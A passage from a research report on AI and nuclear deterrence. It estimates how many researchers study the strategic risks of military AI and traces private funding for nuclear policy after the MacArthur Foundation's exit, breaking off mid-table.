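People who care only about AGI also have a reason to fund some of this work. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that nuclear weapons limit what a technologically dominant state can impose on its rivals. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little power to coerce Russia on the matters Russia cares about most. A country that wins the race to AGI might be able to dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival, but only if AI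 removes that limit.

### Whether AI can undo nuclear deterrence

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who worked on technology competition with China, think the limit will probably survive. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. To remove it, an attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the rival's leaders off from them, or shoot down whatever they launched in reply. AI could help with each of these tasks, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt it would help enough.

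Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound and must cover tens of millions of square miles of increasingly noisy ocean. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic disturbances and satellite images of a submarine's wake. The defender could use decoys, including underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. A single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

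Missiles on trucks look more vulnerable, since machine learning is good at picking vehicles out of masses of satellite images. The owner can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks and driving faster. Missile defence is harder still. Winter-Levy cites talk in the United States of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He and Lalwani are least certain about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. An attacker can't test its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war.

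Their argument relies heavily on the attacker's need to succeed everywhere at once. Suppose a rival has 100 separate launchers, and AI gives the attacker a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is about 90 per cent, so about one attack in ten would still leave the rival with at least one launcher to fire back. In practice the chances are not independent, because one trick that fools the software could save many launchers together, and no leader could rehearse the attack to find out whether it would.

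*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues the opposite, that a large enough lead in AI could let one power disarm another. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept part of this. If AI advances within months from below human ability to far above it, a rival may not have time to respond. The rival might also not know that it needed to respond, because a breakthrough in analysing intelligence that a state already collects would be invisible from outside. As a partial precedent, from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy could at times track Soviet submarines better than most people realised, though never well enough to destroy the whole force. American policy has also long held that reducing the damage from retaliation is worth something even when preventing it is impossible, and a government that thinks this way might find a 95 per cent success rate tempting.

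The more important qualification is that deterrence could survive AI by means that increase the risk of an accidental launch. Threatened states may build more warheads, drive their missile trucks faster, cut back on radio contact or allow lower-ranking commanders to launch. Each of these steps helps to preserve a second strike, but Winter-Levy says that they also feed an arms race and make accidents more likely. Ruhl's argument depends only on the accidents and misperceptions, not on AI making a disarming strike possible.

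*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives the sceptics' reasons in detail without adopting their conclusion. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He observes that many alarming scenarios assume armed forces will behave foolishly. Armed forces want systems that work and test them heavily, and leaders dislike handing over decisions about nuclear use. Software that detects a launch sooner could also give a president more time to think.

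Horowitz considers the opposing case just as logical. Since there is no body of data on real nuclear attacks, developers would have to train warning software on simulated ones, and it may fail when something unfamiliar happens. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that his computer's report of an American attack was false. A later officer with better software might trust it and pass a false report on. Horowitz concludes that there isn't yet evidence to decide between the two cases, because states have barely begun to put AI into nuclear systems.

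Horowitz's theory is that the danger will be greatest at the start, when people trust a new technology more than it deserves, because overconfidence feeds automation bias. People then lose faith in the technology after disappointments and eventually learn what it can do. Too little trust can also do harm, because an officer might ignore a tool that would have exposed a false alarm. How far a state goes with AI also depends on how sure it is that its weapons would survive an attack, so North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted to automate than the United States. He treats this as a prediction to test over the coming years.

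His policy advice is close to Ruhl's. He favours confidence-building measures, including a shared commitment to human control of nuclear launches and an incidents agreement of the kind that CNAS explored. He acknowledges that states that doubt their second-strike capability have the most reason to automate, so they are the least likely to sign.

Other sceptics mainly object that attention goes to the wrong risks. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the headlines about language models firing nuclear weapons that followed Payne's experiment distract from more realistic threats. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, expects AI's main effect to be on how people reason about escalation and bargaining. Both are fair criticisms of the press coverage, but they hardly weaken the case for the field, because most of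 it is concerned with people acting on bad advice. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns of inadvertent escalation without assuming that a machine launches missiles.

### Where these views part from the case for more funding

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact, and different answers would move different people.

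1. How much does military AI add to the chance of a great-power or nuclear war? If it adds a tenth, strategic research can compete with almost any other cause. If it adds a thousandth, a humanitarian donor can reasonably look elsewhere. At present people answer from their view of how armies behave, and a record of near-accidents with AI systems, or of years of careful use without any, would be better evidence.

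2. How large is the field already? The answer still turns on whether government staff and secret work count, and the comparison with AGI depends on the same choice.

3. What limits the field? Winter-Levy describes AI experts who don't know nuclear strategy and nuclear experts who can't keep up with AI, which fits the talent shortage that Ruhl reported. Secrecy is a separate limit, since a private donor can pay for a fellowship but not for access to an early-warning centre.

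4. Does research change what states do? The votes of 163 governments have not bound Russia or the United States, so campaigners have reason to doubt that a good report will. Horowitz's hope is that rivals share an interest in avoiding an accidental war and will act on it. But if that interest is strong enough, they might take the same precautions without any outside research.

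## How many researchers there are and where they work

Nobody appears to have published a count of the people who study the strategic risks of military AI. Founders Pledge called the risks of AI-enabled warfare "under-studied" in 2022, while AI Frontiers describes Payne's experiment as one of "scores" of academic and think-tank projects on AI and nuclear war. Both can be right, because a project may involve two people for a few months, and the same people often work on several projects in turn.

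Publication counts are a poor guide to how many researchers work on the strategic and catastrophic risks of military AI. *Military Applications of Machine Learning* (2024) maps a literature led by the United States, China, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Most of it is in engineering and computing journals, and its main themes include soldiers' psychological disorders and military medicine but not strategy. Rezk and Mahmoud (2025) come closer by studying the literature on AI in armed conflict, where the United States leads by a wide margin with 181 documents, but they focus on humanitarian action, international law and conflict resolution. Publications are also a weaker guide to human labour than they used to be. Language models did the primary drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), while people directed, checked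 and revised the text.

That leaves counting people, which means deciding who belongs to the field.

### The groups and what they produce

About a dozen institutes produce much of the public work, and for most of them military AI is one subject among several. One example is the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whose *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* project has 13 named experts, including three adjuncts, who have a looser tie to the institute. Seven of the 13 belong to its technology programme and two to its defence programme. The project has five lines of work. One concerns how military AI systems can fail, and another how Chinese decisions about AI affect stability. The other three mostly deal with computing hardware, economic policy and the dangers of advanced AI in general. CNAS lists 34 publications and media items for the project. Judging by titles and summaries,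 13 are mainly about military AI or autonomous weapons, including *Safe and Effective*, which is about testing such systems. None of these is among the first ten items listed, which seem to be the newest and cover subjects such as chip smuggling and who will make money on AI.

The research organisation RAND has a similar spread. RAND Europe (2024) drew up a framework of the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI for Britain's defence and foreign ministries, after noting that most earlier research had dealt with the tactical level. The framework covers subjects from alliances and deterrence to nuclear war, as well as effects on the economy and society. In the United States, RAND has at least two centres that study AGI, including the one where Sarma and colleagues work.

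The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University specialises in evidence about what armed forces are buying. Its report *China's Military AI Wish List* draws on thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. This work requires staff who read Chinese and know military procurement, and it gives strategists firmer evidence than official speeches do. CSET also produced *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026).

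Two other American groups concentrate on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and both rely heavily on meetings. The Institute for Security and Technology held a workshop where people from universities, industry, government and the military worked through scenarios for the next five years (*Q&A*, 2025). The institute then published *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control, Communications* (2025), with comments from two employees of the company Scale AI. The Federation of American Scientists runs roundtables and writes up the results. Its *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) has produced five memos, two on military uses (NC3 and military integration) and the others on biology, cyber operations and AGI. A later roundtable, held with the Future of Life Institute in February 2026, led to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which looks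 at how AI might reduce nuclear risk as well as add to it.

University groups are smaller, and students do part of the work. At the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, which Michael Horowitz directs, five student fellows compared the military AI policies of six countries. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), which UNIDIR commissioned to inform future multilateral agreements, describes its results as preliminary. The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab combines nuclear strategy with data and games. Its founder, Andrew Reddie, co-wrote this year's paper with Panda on why language models escalate. Several Stanford researchers, including Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs wargames at the Hoover Institution, worked on the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues.

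In Europe, the Stockholm institute SIPRI publishes the most on the link between AI and nuclear weapons, with at least four publications between June 2025 and February 2026. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) argue that a promise to keep a "human in the loop" is too vague, and that states should agree on how far and in what ways AI may be used in nuclear systems. The European Leadership Network has commissioned annotated bibliographies of the debates inside nuclear-armed states, such as Russia and France. These are useful because most of the sources are in languages that American strategists don't read. The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a small London think tank, works on nuclear risk reduction and published a study as early as 2016 on whether drones could make missile submarines easier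 to find.

China's contribution is the hardest to describe from outside. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University is the Chinese institute best known abroad, partly because it is the Chinese side of the Brookings Institution's talks on military AI. Those talks have produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which matters because two governments can hardly agree on a rule for "autonomous" systems while they define the word differently.

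### A bounded estimate

The following estimate is this report's own. It covers researchers outside government and is in full-time equivalents (FTE), each of which is one person's full working time. The first step is to count the people whom eight of these groups name in connection with the subject, on a staff page or in a publication.

The CNAS figure comes from a full project list. SIPRI's seven are the three authors above and four colleagues whom SIPRI thanks in its October 2025 paper. The other groups' figures are counts of individual names, so they are probably too low. The Perry World House figure includes only Horowitz, because its student fellows spend most of their time on their degrees.

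The second step is to assume what share of their time researchers spend on military AI. At CNAS, 13 of 34 listed items (38 per cent) were about military AI, as were two of five memos at the Federation of American Scientists. The estimate therefore uses a low share of 20 per cent and a high share of 60 per cent.

| Group | People named | FTE at 20% | FTE at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 13 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
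| SIPRI | 7 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| CSET | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Berkeley Risk and Security Lab | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Stanford | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Perry World House | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| European Leadership Network | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 30 | 6 | 18 |

The third step adds five groups that have no usable list of names: RAND, the Federation of American Scientists, UNIDIR, BASIC and Tsinghua. At two to eight people each, they add 10 to 40, for a total of 40 to 70.

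The last step is to add researchers who work outside the 13 listed groups. The Institute for Security and Technology thanked three outside experts for their insights on AI and nuclear weapons. Two of them, Herbert Lin of Stanford and Paul Scharre of CNAS, came from groups on the list, and the third, Peter Hayes, did not. A sample of three well-known people will overstate how complete the list is, and important work has come from outside it, including Payne's at King's College London. If the listed groups employ between one third and two thirds of the field, multiplying the low total by 1.5 and the high total by 3 gives 60 to 210 people. That is 12 FTE if the 60 spend 20 per cent of their time on this research, and 126 FTE if the 210 spend 60 per cent.

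The field has between 12 and 126 full-time-equivalent researchers outside government. A reasonable single guess is about 40, the geometric mean of those two figures. The true number is unlikely to be at either end of the range, because every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction.

Uncertainty about how people divide their time accounts for a factor of three, and uncertainty about how many people there are accounts for a factor of 3.5. A short questionnaire sent to the people on the list could remove much of the uncertainty about their time.

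The estimate also depends heavily on how the field is defined. Only two of the 13 military items at CNAS are mainly about nuclear weapons, whereas the project at the Institute for Security and Technology is entirely about them. If between a quarter and a half of the field's time goes to AI and nuclear risk, that subject has between 3 and 63 FTE. A broader definition would count all policy work on military AI, which adds humanitarian lawyers, treaty campaigners, ethicists and people who advise on procurement. If this broader field is three to five times the size of the strategic field, the total is 36 to 630 FTE, but that ratio is a guess because there is no good list to scale from.

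| What counts | Low | High | Single guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and nuclear risk only | 3 | 63 | 14 |
| Strategic risks of military AI | 12 | 126 | 39 |
| All military-AI policy | 36 | 630 | 150 |

The "scores" of projects mentioned in AI Frontiers allow a rough check on the guess of 14 FTE for AI and nuclear risk. If there were 60 projects over three years, and each took two people half a year, they took 60 person-years in total, or 20 FTE at any one time, which is close to that guess. A critic who sees scores of projects and an advocate who sees a tiny field may therefore be describing the same work, done by the equivalent of about 20 full-time researchers.

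### Disciplines, career stages and countries

Most people on the list are strategists or policy analysts with a background in security studies. They write reports, brief officials and draft proposed rules. Far fewer design wargames, which take months to prepare and need players with military or government experience.

Many lawyers take part in the wider debate on military AI, but few work on its strategic and catastrophic risks, since the laws of war hardly address whether software alarms a nuclear rival. Legal work on arms control and verification would help most, but few international lawyers specialize in it.

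Most machine-learning researchers who study these risks do so alongside other work. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, who presented work on autonomous weapons at a leading machine-learning conference, belong to Harvard Medical School and the MIT Media Lab rather than to security policy institutes. The abstract of *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* ends by inviting more AI researchers into the policy discussion, which suggests that few had joined it. Researchers from other fields also contribute occasionally. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a model from finance to study a race to AGI. In the model, a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, so the harm cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy, and even a larger catastrophe would deter nobody. He suggests that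 the result may extend to autonomous weapons. He would not appear in a count of specialists, although his argument bears directly on whether shared fear will make rivals slow down.

Published staff lists are weighted towards senior people. Nine of the 13 people at CNAS have senior titles, and two are listed as researchers. The lists exaggerate the imbalance, since institutes put their directors on project pages and often leave their assistants off. Early-career opportunities are largely short programmes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, runs one for graduate students and young professionals in nuclear policy. According to CSIS's *On the Horizon* (2025), it lasts six months, brings participants to Washington each month to meet senior officials and experts, and requires a written paper. The programme does not create posts for participants to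 move into, though many of its alumni stay in the nuclear field.

Retention has also been a problem. In N Square's *Greater Than*, a 2019 report on people who work on nuclear threats, newer professionals said that elitism, lack of diversity, competition and poor work-life balance were driving many of their peers out. The report is seven years old and covers the nuclear field as a whole, but researchers on military AI come from the same institutes, and anyone with technical skills has better-paid options.

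Of the 30 people named above, 22 work for American institutions and the other eight for European ones. This is partly because of how the groups were chosen, since institutes that publish in English are easier to find. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network has gathered work by Asian authors in *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*. Manpreet Sethi examines how AI could undermine deterrence, Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat discuss the escalation risks of putting it into nuclear systems, and Suon Choi covers South Korea's rapid adoption of military AI. A fair count would include them, and their regions matter a great deal. India and Pakistan share a border, so a missile can cross from one to the other in minutes, and a false alarm would leave even less time to respond than one between Washington and Moscow.

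Counting researchers by country also obscures divisions within national debates. SIPRI (2026) finds that in India retired officers call for human oversight, transparency and confidence-building measures, while academics concentrate on escalation. The European Leadership Network's bibliography of Russian work draws on journals where military authors write about early warning and the command of nuclear forces, and on others where international relations scholars write about arms control and strategic stability. The two groups only occasionally overlap, so a Russian officer who knows how an early-warning system might fail may never speak to the diplomat who would negotiate a rule about it.

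The largest uncertainty about where researchers work concerns China. Chinese institutes publish on military AI in both Chinese and English, and many have ties to the state that make it hard to separate independent from official work. The government's position also shifts. SIPRI notes that China affirmed human control over nuclear use with the United States in 2024, but that its 2025 arms control white paper returned to a broader phrase about "relevant weapon systems". Chinese scholars are better placed than foreigners to explain that change, if they are free to discuss it.

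### Subjects with almost nobody on them

Researchers have an incentive to call their own subject neglected, so one such claim is weak evidence. The claims below are stronger evidence because they come from different groups and are consistent with what those groups publish.

The most obvious gap is in NC3. The United States is modernising its nuclear forces, and the Federation of American Scientists observes in *On the Precipice* (2026) that the command system has had less attention from scholars and policymakers than the missiles, submarines and bombers. Secrecy is one reason. Another is probably that a new missile, unlike a change to warning software, has a known price and is built in a factory in some politician's constituency.

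A second neglected subject is what leaders believe about new technology. Daniel Kroth of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, writing for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, says scholars have given significant attention to the concrete effects of new weapons technology but much less to how decision-makers perceive it. Those perceptions depend on experience, professional norms and psychology as well as data. The gap matters because a mistaken belief about a rival's technology is one of the main ways military AI could lead to war. Researchers could study these perceptions through interviews and experiments with officials, but few groups have access to officials.

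Third, little work deals with the information that reaches a human decision-maker. The Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington (NTI 2025) interviewed 32 leading experts after its advisers worried that a "human in the loop" might be necessary but not enough. If AI corrupts or distorts what the president sees, a rule that only the president may order a launch offers limited protection. Governments have concentrated on that rule, probably because it is easy to state and they give up little by adopting it. Checking the sensors, databases and summaries that inform the president is a much larger job.

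There is also little work on testing. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* that governance and standard tests for AI models have not kept pace with their adoption. To set such tests, somebody would have to decide which failures to look for, how often a model may fail, and whether a result from last year's version still applies to this year's. A handful of academics have built benchmarks with simulated crises, but a nuclear command would need tests on its own data.

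Two other subjects get almost no research. The first is how AI might lower nuclear risk, for instance by catching false alarms or helping inspectors check an agreement. The February 2026 roundtable discussed this, and SIPRI's October paper has a section on it, but most of the work on AI and nuclear weapons concerns the dangers. The second is crises that involve neither the United States nor China. Most published scenarios involve the United States, and the Asian authors mentioned above have few counterparts who study, for example, how Indian and Pakistani warning systems would react to each other.

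By contrast, many papers already cover the principle of human control, norms for responsible military use, and competition between the United States and China. A head count therefore overstates what a new researcher adds by writing another paper on those subjects.

### The people outsiders cannot count

All of these figures leave out governments, which may well employ more people on the subject than everyone else combined. A few of these people publish or give interviews, but many more may do neither. League and Dawson wrote their paper on escalation at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Pranay Vaddi, who took a post at Sandia, another such laboratory, discussed AI and launch decisions in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, but he spoke in a personal capacity and said he had spent more time on nuclear weapons than on AI.

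Contractors and research centres close to the armed forces occupy the middle ground. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) is an open report by a centre that does much of its work for the US Navy. It recommends some safety measures specific to nuclear operations, and also recommends that the people responsible for those operations join the wider military effort to make AI reliable. That wider effort complicates any count of researchers, because an engineer who makes a logistics program less likely to fail may also be making a future warning system safer, though nobody would list her as a researcher on nuclear risk.

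The scale can only be illustrated. SIPRI (2025) notes that all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military AI. If each had 5 to 50 people studying how AI could fail in, or disturb, its nuclear forces, the total would be 45 to 450 people, compared with 12 to 126 FTE outside. The true figure could be near zero in North Korea and well over 50 in the United States. Evidence on spending does not settle the number, because a procurement notice for a targeting system does not show whether anyone has been asked to study its effect on a rival. Grantland and colleagues quote a Brookings judgement that outsiders cannot assess with high confidence how mature China's autonomous weapons are. If so, outsiders are also unlikely to know how many people in China study the risks of those weapons.

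Company researchers are a smaller gap in the count. An OpenAI paper describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Armed forces would then have to cope with a century of advances in a decade, and submarines designed to stay hidden for forty years might be detectable sooner. The technical staff who do such work know what the next models can do, which few strategists know, but they appear on no list of researchers in this field, and their employer may move them to other work at any time.

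The hidden workforce's research topics matter more to a donor than its size. For example, if forty government analysts already test warning software, another private study of such software is less valuable. But their work would contribute little to a dialogue between India and Pakistan, or to research that China and the United States would both have to trust.

### How the field compares with AI safety and nuclear policy

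The most recent count of people in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, found about 1,100 FTE in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts about 600 of them in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. If this reference's guess of 39 FTE studying the strategic risks of military AI is right, AI safety is about 28 times as large as that field. Across the full range of the guess, the ratio runs from about 9 to 92.

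That count is one person's estimate. He listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he called an intuitive guess for each. Readers found errors in both directions. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTE. Another reader noted that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true present total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or between 1,650 and 2,200. He also admitted that his method could miss many staff who work on safety only part of the time.

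That last weakness makes the comparison uneven. The estimate for military AI includes part-time work, which makes up most of the field. If it counted only people who work solely on military AI risks, the total might fall to about a dozen. Adding part-timers to the AI safety count would make that count even larger. The two fields also overlap, since several people at CNAS work on governing advanced AI and could reasonably appear in both counts.

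Two older estimates show how much the count depends on who does it. For 2022, the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTE. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI* used a database of staff at each organisation and got averages of 196 technical and 151 in governance and strategy. The totals of 400 and 347 are close, but the splits differ. The second estimate's 90 per cent ranges were 76 to 536 and 51 to 359, each spanning about a factor of seven, so a factor of ten is not surprising for military AI, where the lists are worse.

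AI safety has grown fast. Its technical side has grown by about 21 per cent a year in full-time equivalents (FTE), and the number of researchers who use the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. Research on the strategic risks of military AI has no such label, so it is hard to tell whether that field has grown. The roundtables, student projects and SIPRI papers of the last two years suggest that it has, but CNAS's newest publications suggest that some of its people have moved to other subjects.

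The closest thing to a count of people in nuclear policy is a survey from December 2021, when a contractor for the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works on nuclear weapons, circulated a questionnaire widely in the international nuclear policy community. The fund's *Evolving the Field* (2022) reports 158 responses, so the community has at least 158 people, including activists and funders as well as researchers. If between a tenth and a third of recipients responded, it would number roughly 470 to 1,580. Even the lower figure is several times the number of FTE in military AI risk research, though some people belong to both fields.

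Accounts of the size of the nuclear field differ because they cover different groups of people. 80,000 Hours' *Where are all the nuclear experts?* is about people who think in public about whether nuclear weapons will be used and how to prevent it. It says that the nuclear expert has "all but disappeared" since the Cold War, when people such as Thomas Schelling and Carl Sagan devoted much of their careers to the danger. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* studies the American nuclear security workforce, which guards, maintains and runs the system. It describes a large body of civilian, military and contractor staff who face new demands as the country modernises its arsenal.

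Research on military AI is also split between people inside and outside government. Those outside are the ones who have to reassure a rival or persuade a parliament, and private donors can increase their number more easily. Ten more full-time researchers would increase the estimated number working on military AI outside government by about a quarter, but would increase the number working on AI safety by less than one per cent.

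## How much private money there is

Few donors give money specifically for research on the strategic risks of military AI. Many of the institutes that do this research have long relied on grants for nuclear policy in general, and those grants have shrunk. Estimating the private money therefore means starting with those grants and working out how much of them goes to work on military AI.

### What the MacArthur Foundation took with it

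Private donors have been leaving this area for forty years. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, according to figures that *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) takes from a former vice president of the MacArthur Foundation. MacArthur stayed longer than most. From 1984 it made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth roughly $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*.

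In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would leave the nuclear field. The goal of its programme, Nuclear Challenges, was to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate existing stocks, but a review had concluded that the programme would not meet this goal in time. The foundation then spent about $30 million on final grants over three years, and the programme closed in 2024 (MacArthur Foundation, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*, 2024).

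MacArthur supplied about a third of the field's money in a normal year, so a third is the better estimate of what the field lost. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) found that MacArthur gave about $15 million a year out of $47 million, or 32 per cent, on average from 2014 to 2020. People in the field often put the share at about half, which is right for 2018 but too high for the period as a whole. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, a 2022 post by a staff member at the donor adviser Longview, cites two estimates for 2018: 54 per cent of $51.9 million, and 45 per cent of $81 million. They imply that MacArthur gave $28 million or $36 million that year, about twice its usual amount.

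Most donors make project grants, which tie the money to one piece of work. MacArthur also gave core funding, which an organisation may spend on staff and running costs as it sees fit. The largest part of its final grants was $12.8 million in core funding for ten established organisations. An institute can use core funding to pay a nuclear specialist while she spends six months learning how language models work, which few project grants would cover. By mid-2024 nearly half of the ten had found some replacement money, though most were still worried about the future. A few organisations that MacArthur had paid to bring in new people told its evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

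### The yearly totals, and why they disagree

The usual source for yearly totals is the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of foundation grants. A related publication, the Peace and Security Funding Index, comes from Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group, respectively an organisation that collects data on foundations and a network of donors. The Index covers private foundations, public charities and community foundations, so it probably misses wealthy individuals who give directly. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, reproduces the Map's totals for nuclear issues up to 2021:

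| Year | Philanthropic grants on nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

These second-hand figures seem to show a fall of two thirds in three years, before MacArthur had finished. Part of that fall is probably an artefact. In October 2020, *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders* (Longley, 2020) reported that the Index put nuclear grants for 2018 at $37 million. Longview's post, early in 2022, gave $51.9 million for the same year from the same Index, and Manifold's copy of the Map has $83.7 million. If the totals for a given year keep growing as funders report late, the 2021 figure was also too low when someone copied it. The compilers may also have changed how they count a grant that covers several subjects.

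An average over several years is more reliable than any single year's total. The six totals average $52 million, close to Toma's $47 million. Very little of that money was for military AI. MacArthur's final grants had four themes (new people, alternatives to deterrence, the security risks of nuclear power, and support for established organisations), none of which was AI. The older funding helped this field mainly by keeping nuclear specialists employed.

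### The replacement that failed

Toma expected MacArthur's exit to cost the field only about $5 million a year, the difference between MacArthur's $15 million and the $10 million that Longview then expected to give. Her estimate was too optimistic, although she had an interest in attracting donors and so a reason to overstate the loss. She had led the Peace and Security Funders Group, and a fund run by Founders Pledge helped pay for her report.

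Longview had hired Carl Robichaud, who used to run the nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and had made a first grant of $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks. Then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were major donors to effective altruist causes, collapsed. Longview was left with around $500,000 for nuclear policy in 2023, according to *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in that movement, had meanwhile decided to concentrate on AI safety and biosecurity and did not fill the gap. If Longview's contribution in Toma's calculation is changed from $10 million to $500,000, the shortfall becomes $14.5 million, nearly three times her forecast.

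She also asked whether the remaining donors would keep funding work on new technology, including military AI, or return to traditional subjects. The grants made in 2025 and 2026 give a partial answer.

### Adding up the present grants without counting them twice

The Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest private funder of nuclear policy work. It is separate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank it helps to fund.

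In October 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York made seven grants, totalling $3.21 million, for work on how new technologies affect nuclear risk (Carnegie, *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded*, 2025). In January 2026 it made twenty more, worth $8.23 million (Carnegie, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded*, 2026). On the same day the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of donors that Carnegie organises, announced its first twelve awards, worth $5.44 million (Carnegie, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026).

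The three sums add up to $16.88 million, but that total counts some money twice. The consortium's members don't pool their money. Persbo and Seyle, who both work for one of the members, PAX sapiens, explain that Carnegie circulates the proposals, each member decides which ones to support, and several can share the cost of one project. Carnegie supported eight of the twelve awards and listed its share of those eight again among its own twenty grants.

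| Consortium award | Full award | Carnegie's share | Other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | $680,000 | $385,000 | $295,000 |
| New America | $650,000 | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $600,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | $491,000 | $300,000 | $191,000 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $487,000 | $350,000 | $137,000 |
| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | $473,500 | $300,000 | $173,500 |
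| Search for Common Ground | $450,000 | $450,000 | $0 |
| Inter Mediate | $440,000 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Four awards without Carnegie money | $1,167,500 | $0 | $1,167,500 |
| Total | $5,439,000 | $2,985,000 | $2,454,000 |

The total is $13.89 million after subtracting the $2.985 million that appears twice. This excludes the $10.2 million that members pledged when they launched the consortium, because the pledge pays for awards already counted. Including both the duplicate and the pledge would give $27.1 million, almost double the true figure.

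The consortium depends heavily on Carnegie, which supplied 55 per cent of the first round. The table lists Founders Pledge as a funder of only one award, Inter Mediate's work on crisis channels between nuclear rivals. Carnegie is the only other funder named for that award, so Founders Pledge's share must have been $40,000. The shares of Longview, PAX sapiens and the unnamed "other funders" cannot be separated in the same way.

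By a rough comparison, these donors have replaced well under half of what MacArthur used to give. Longley reported that Carnegie planned about $8 million in nuclear grants for 2020. Its October and January grants total $11.4 million, an increase of $3.4 million, and the other consortium funders added $2.5 million. The total of $5.9 million compares with MacArthur's $15 million a year, before allowing for inflation. This overstates the new annual funding if the grants run for two years, the period applicants had to plan for in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025), and understates it if Longview and others also gave large sums outside the consortium.

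More money should follow. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) put Carnegie's own commitment at up to $4 million over two years, so about $1 million of it remains. If the other members also keep to their pledges, roughly $4.8 million in total is left. Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation has since joined the consortium. The second call opened in April 2026 for projects of up to $1 million, and decisions were expected in late autumn or winter, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* mentions the call but lists no winners. An AI project could fit under any of the call's three themes (escalation and crises, verification, and institutions and talent), although none of them mentions AI.

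### What the grants are for

Counting each award once gives 31 awards: seven from October, twelve that Carnegie chose alone in January, and twelve from the consortium. Their titles and one-sentence descriptions are enough to sort them roughly.

| Subject | Awards | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
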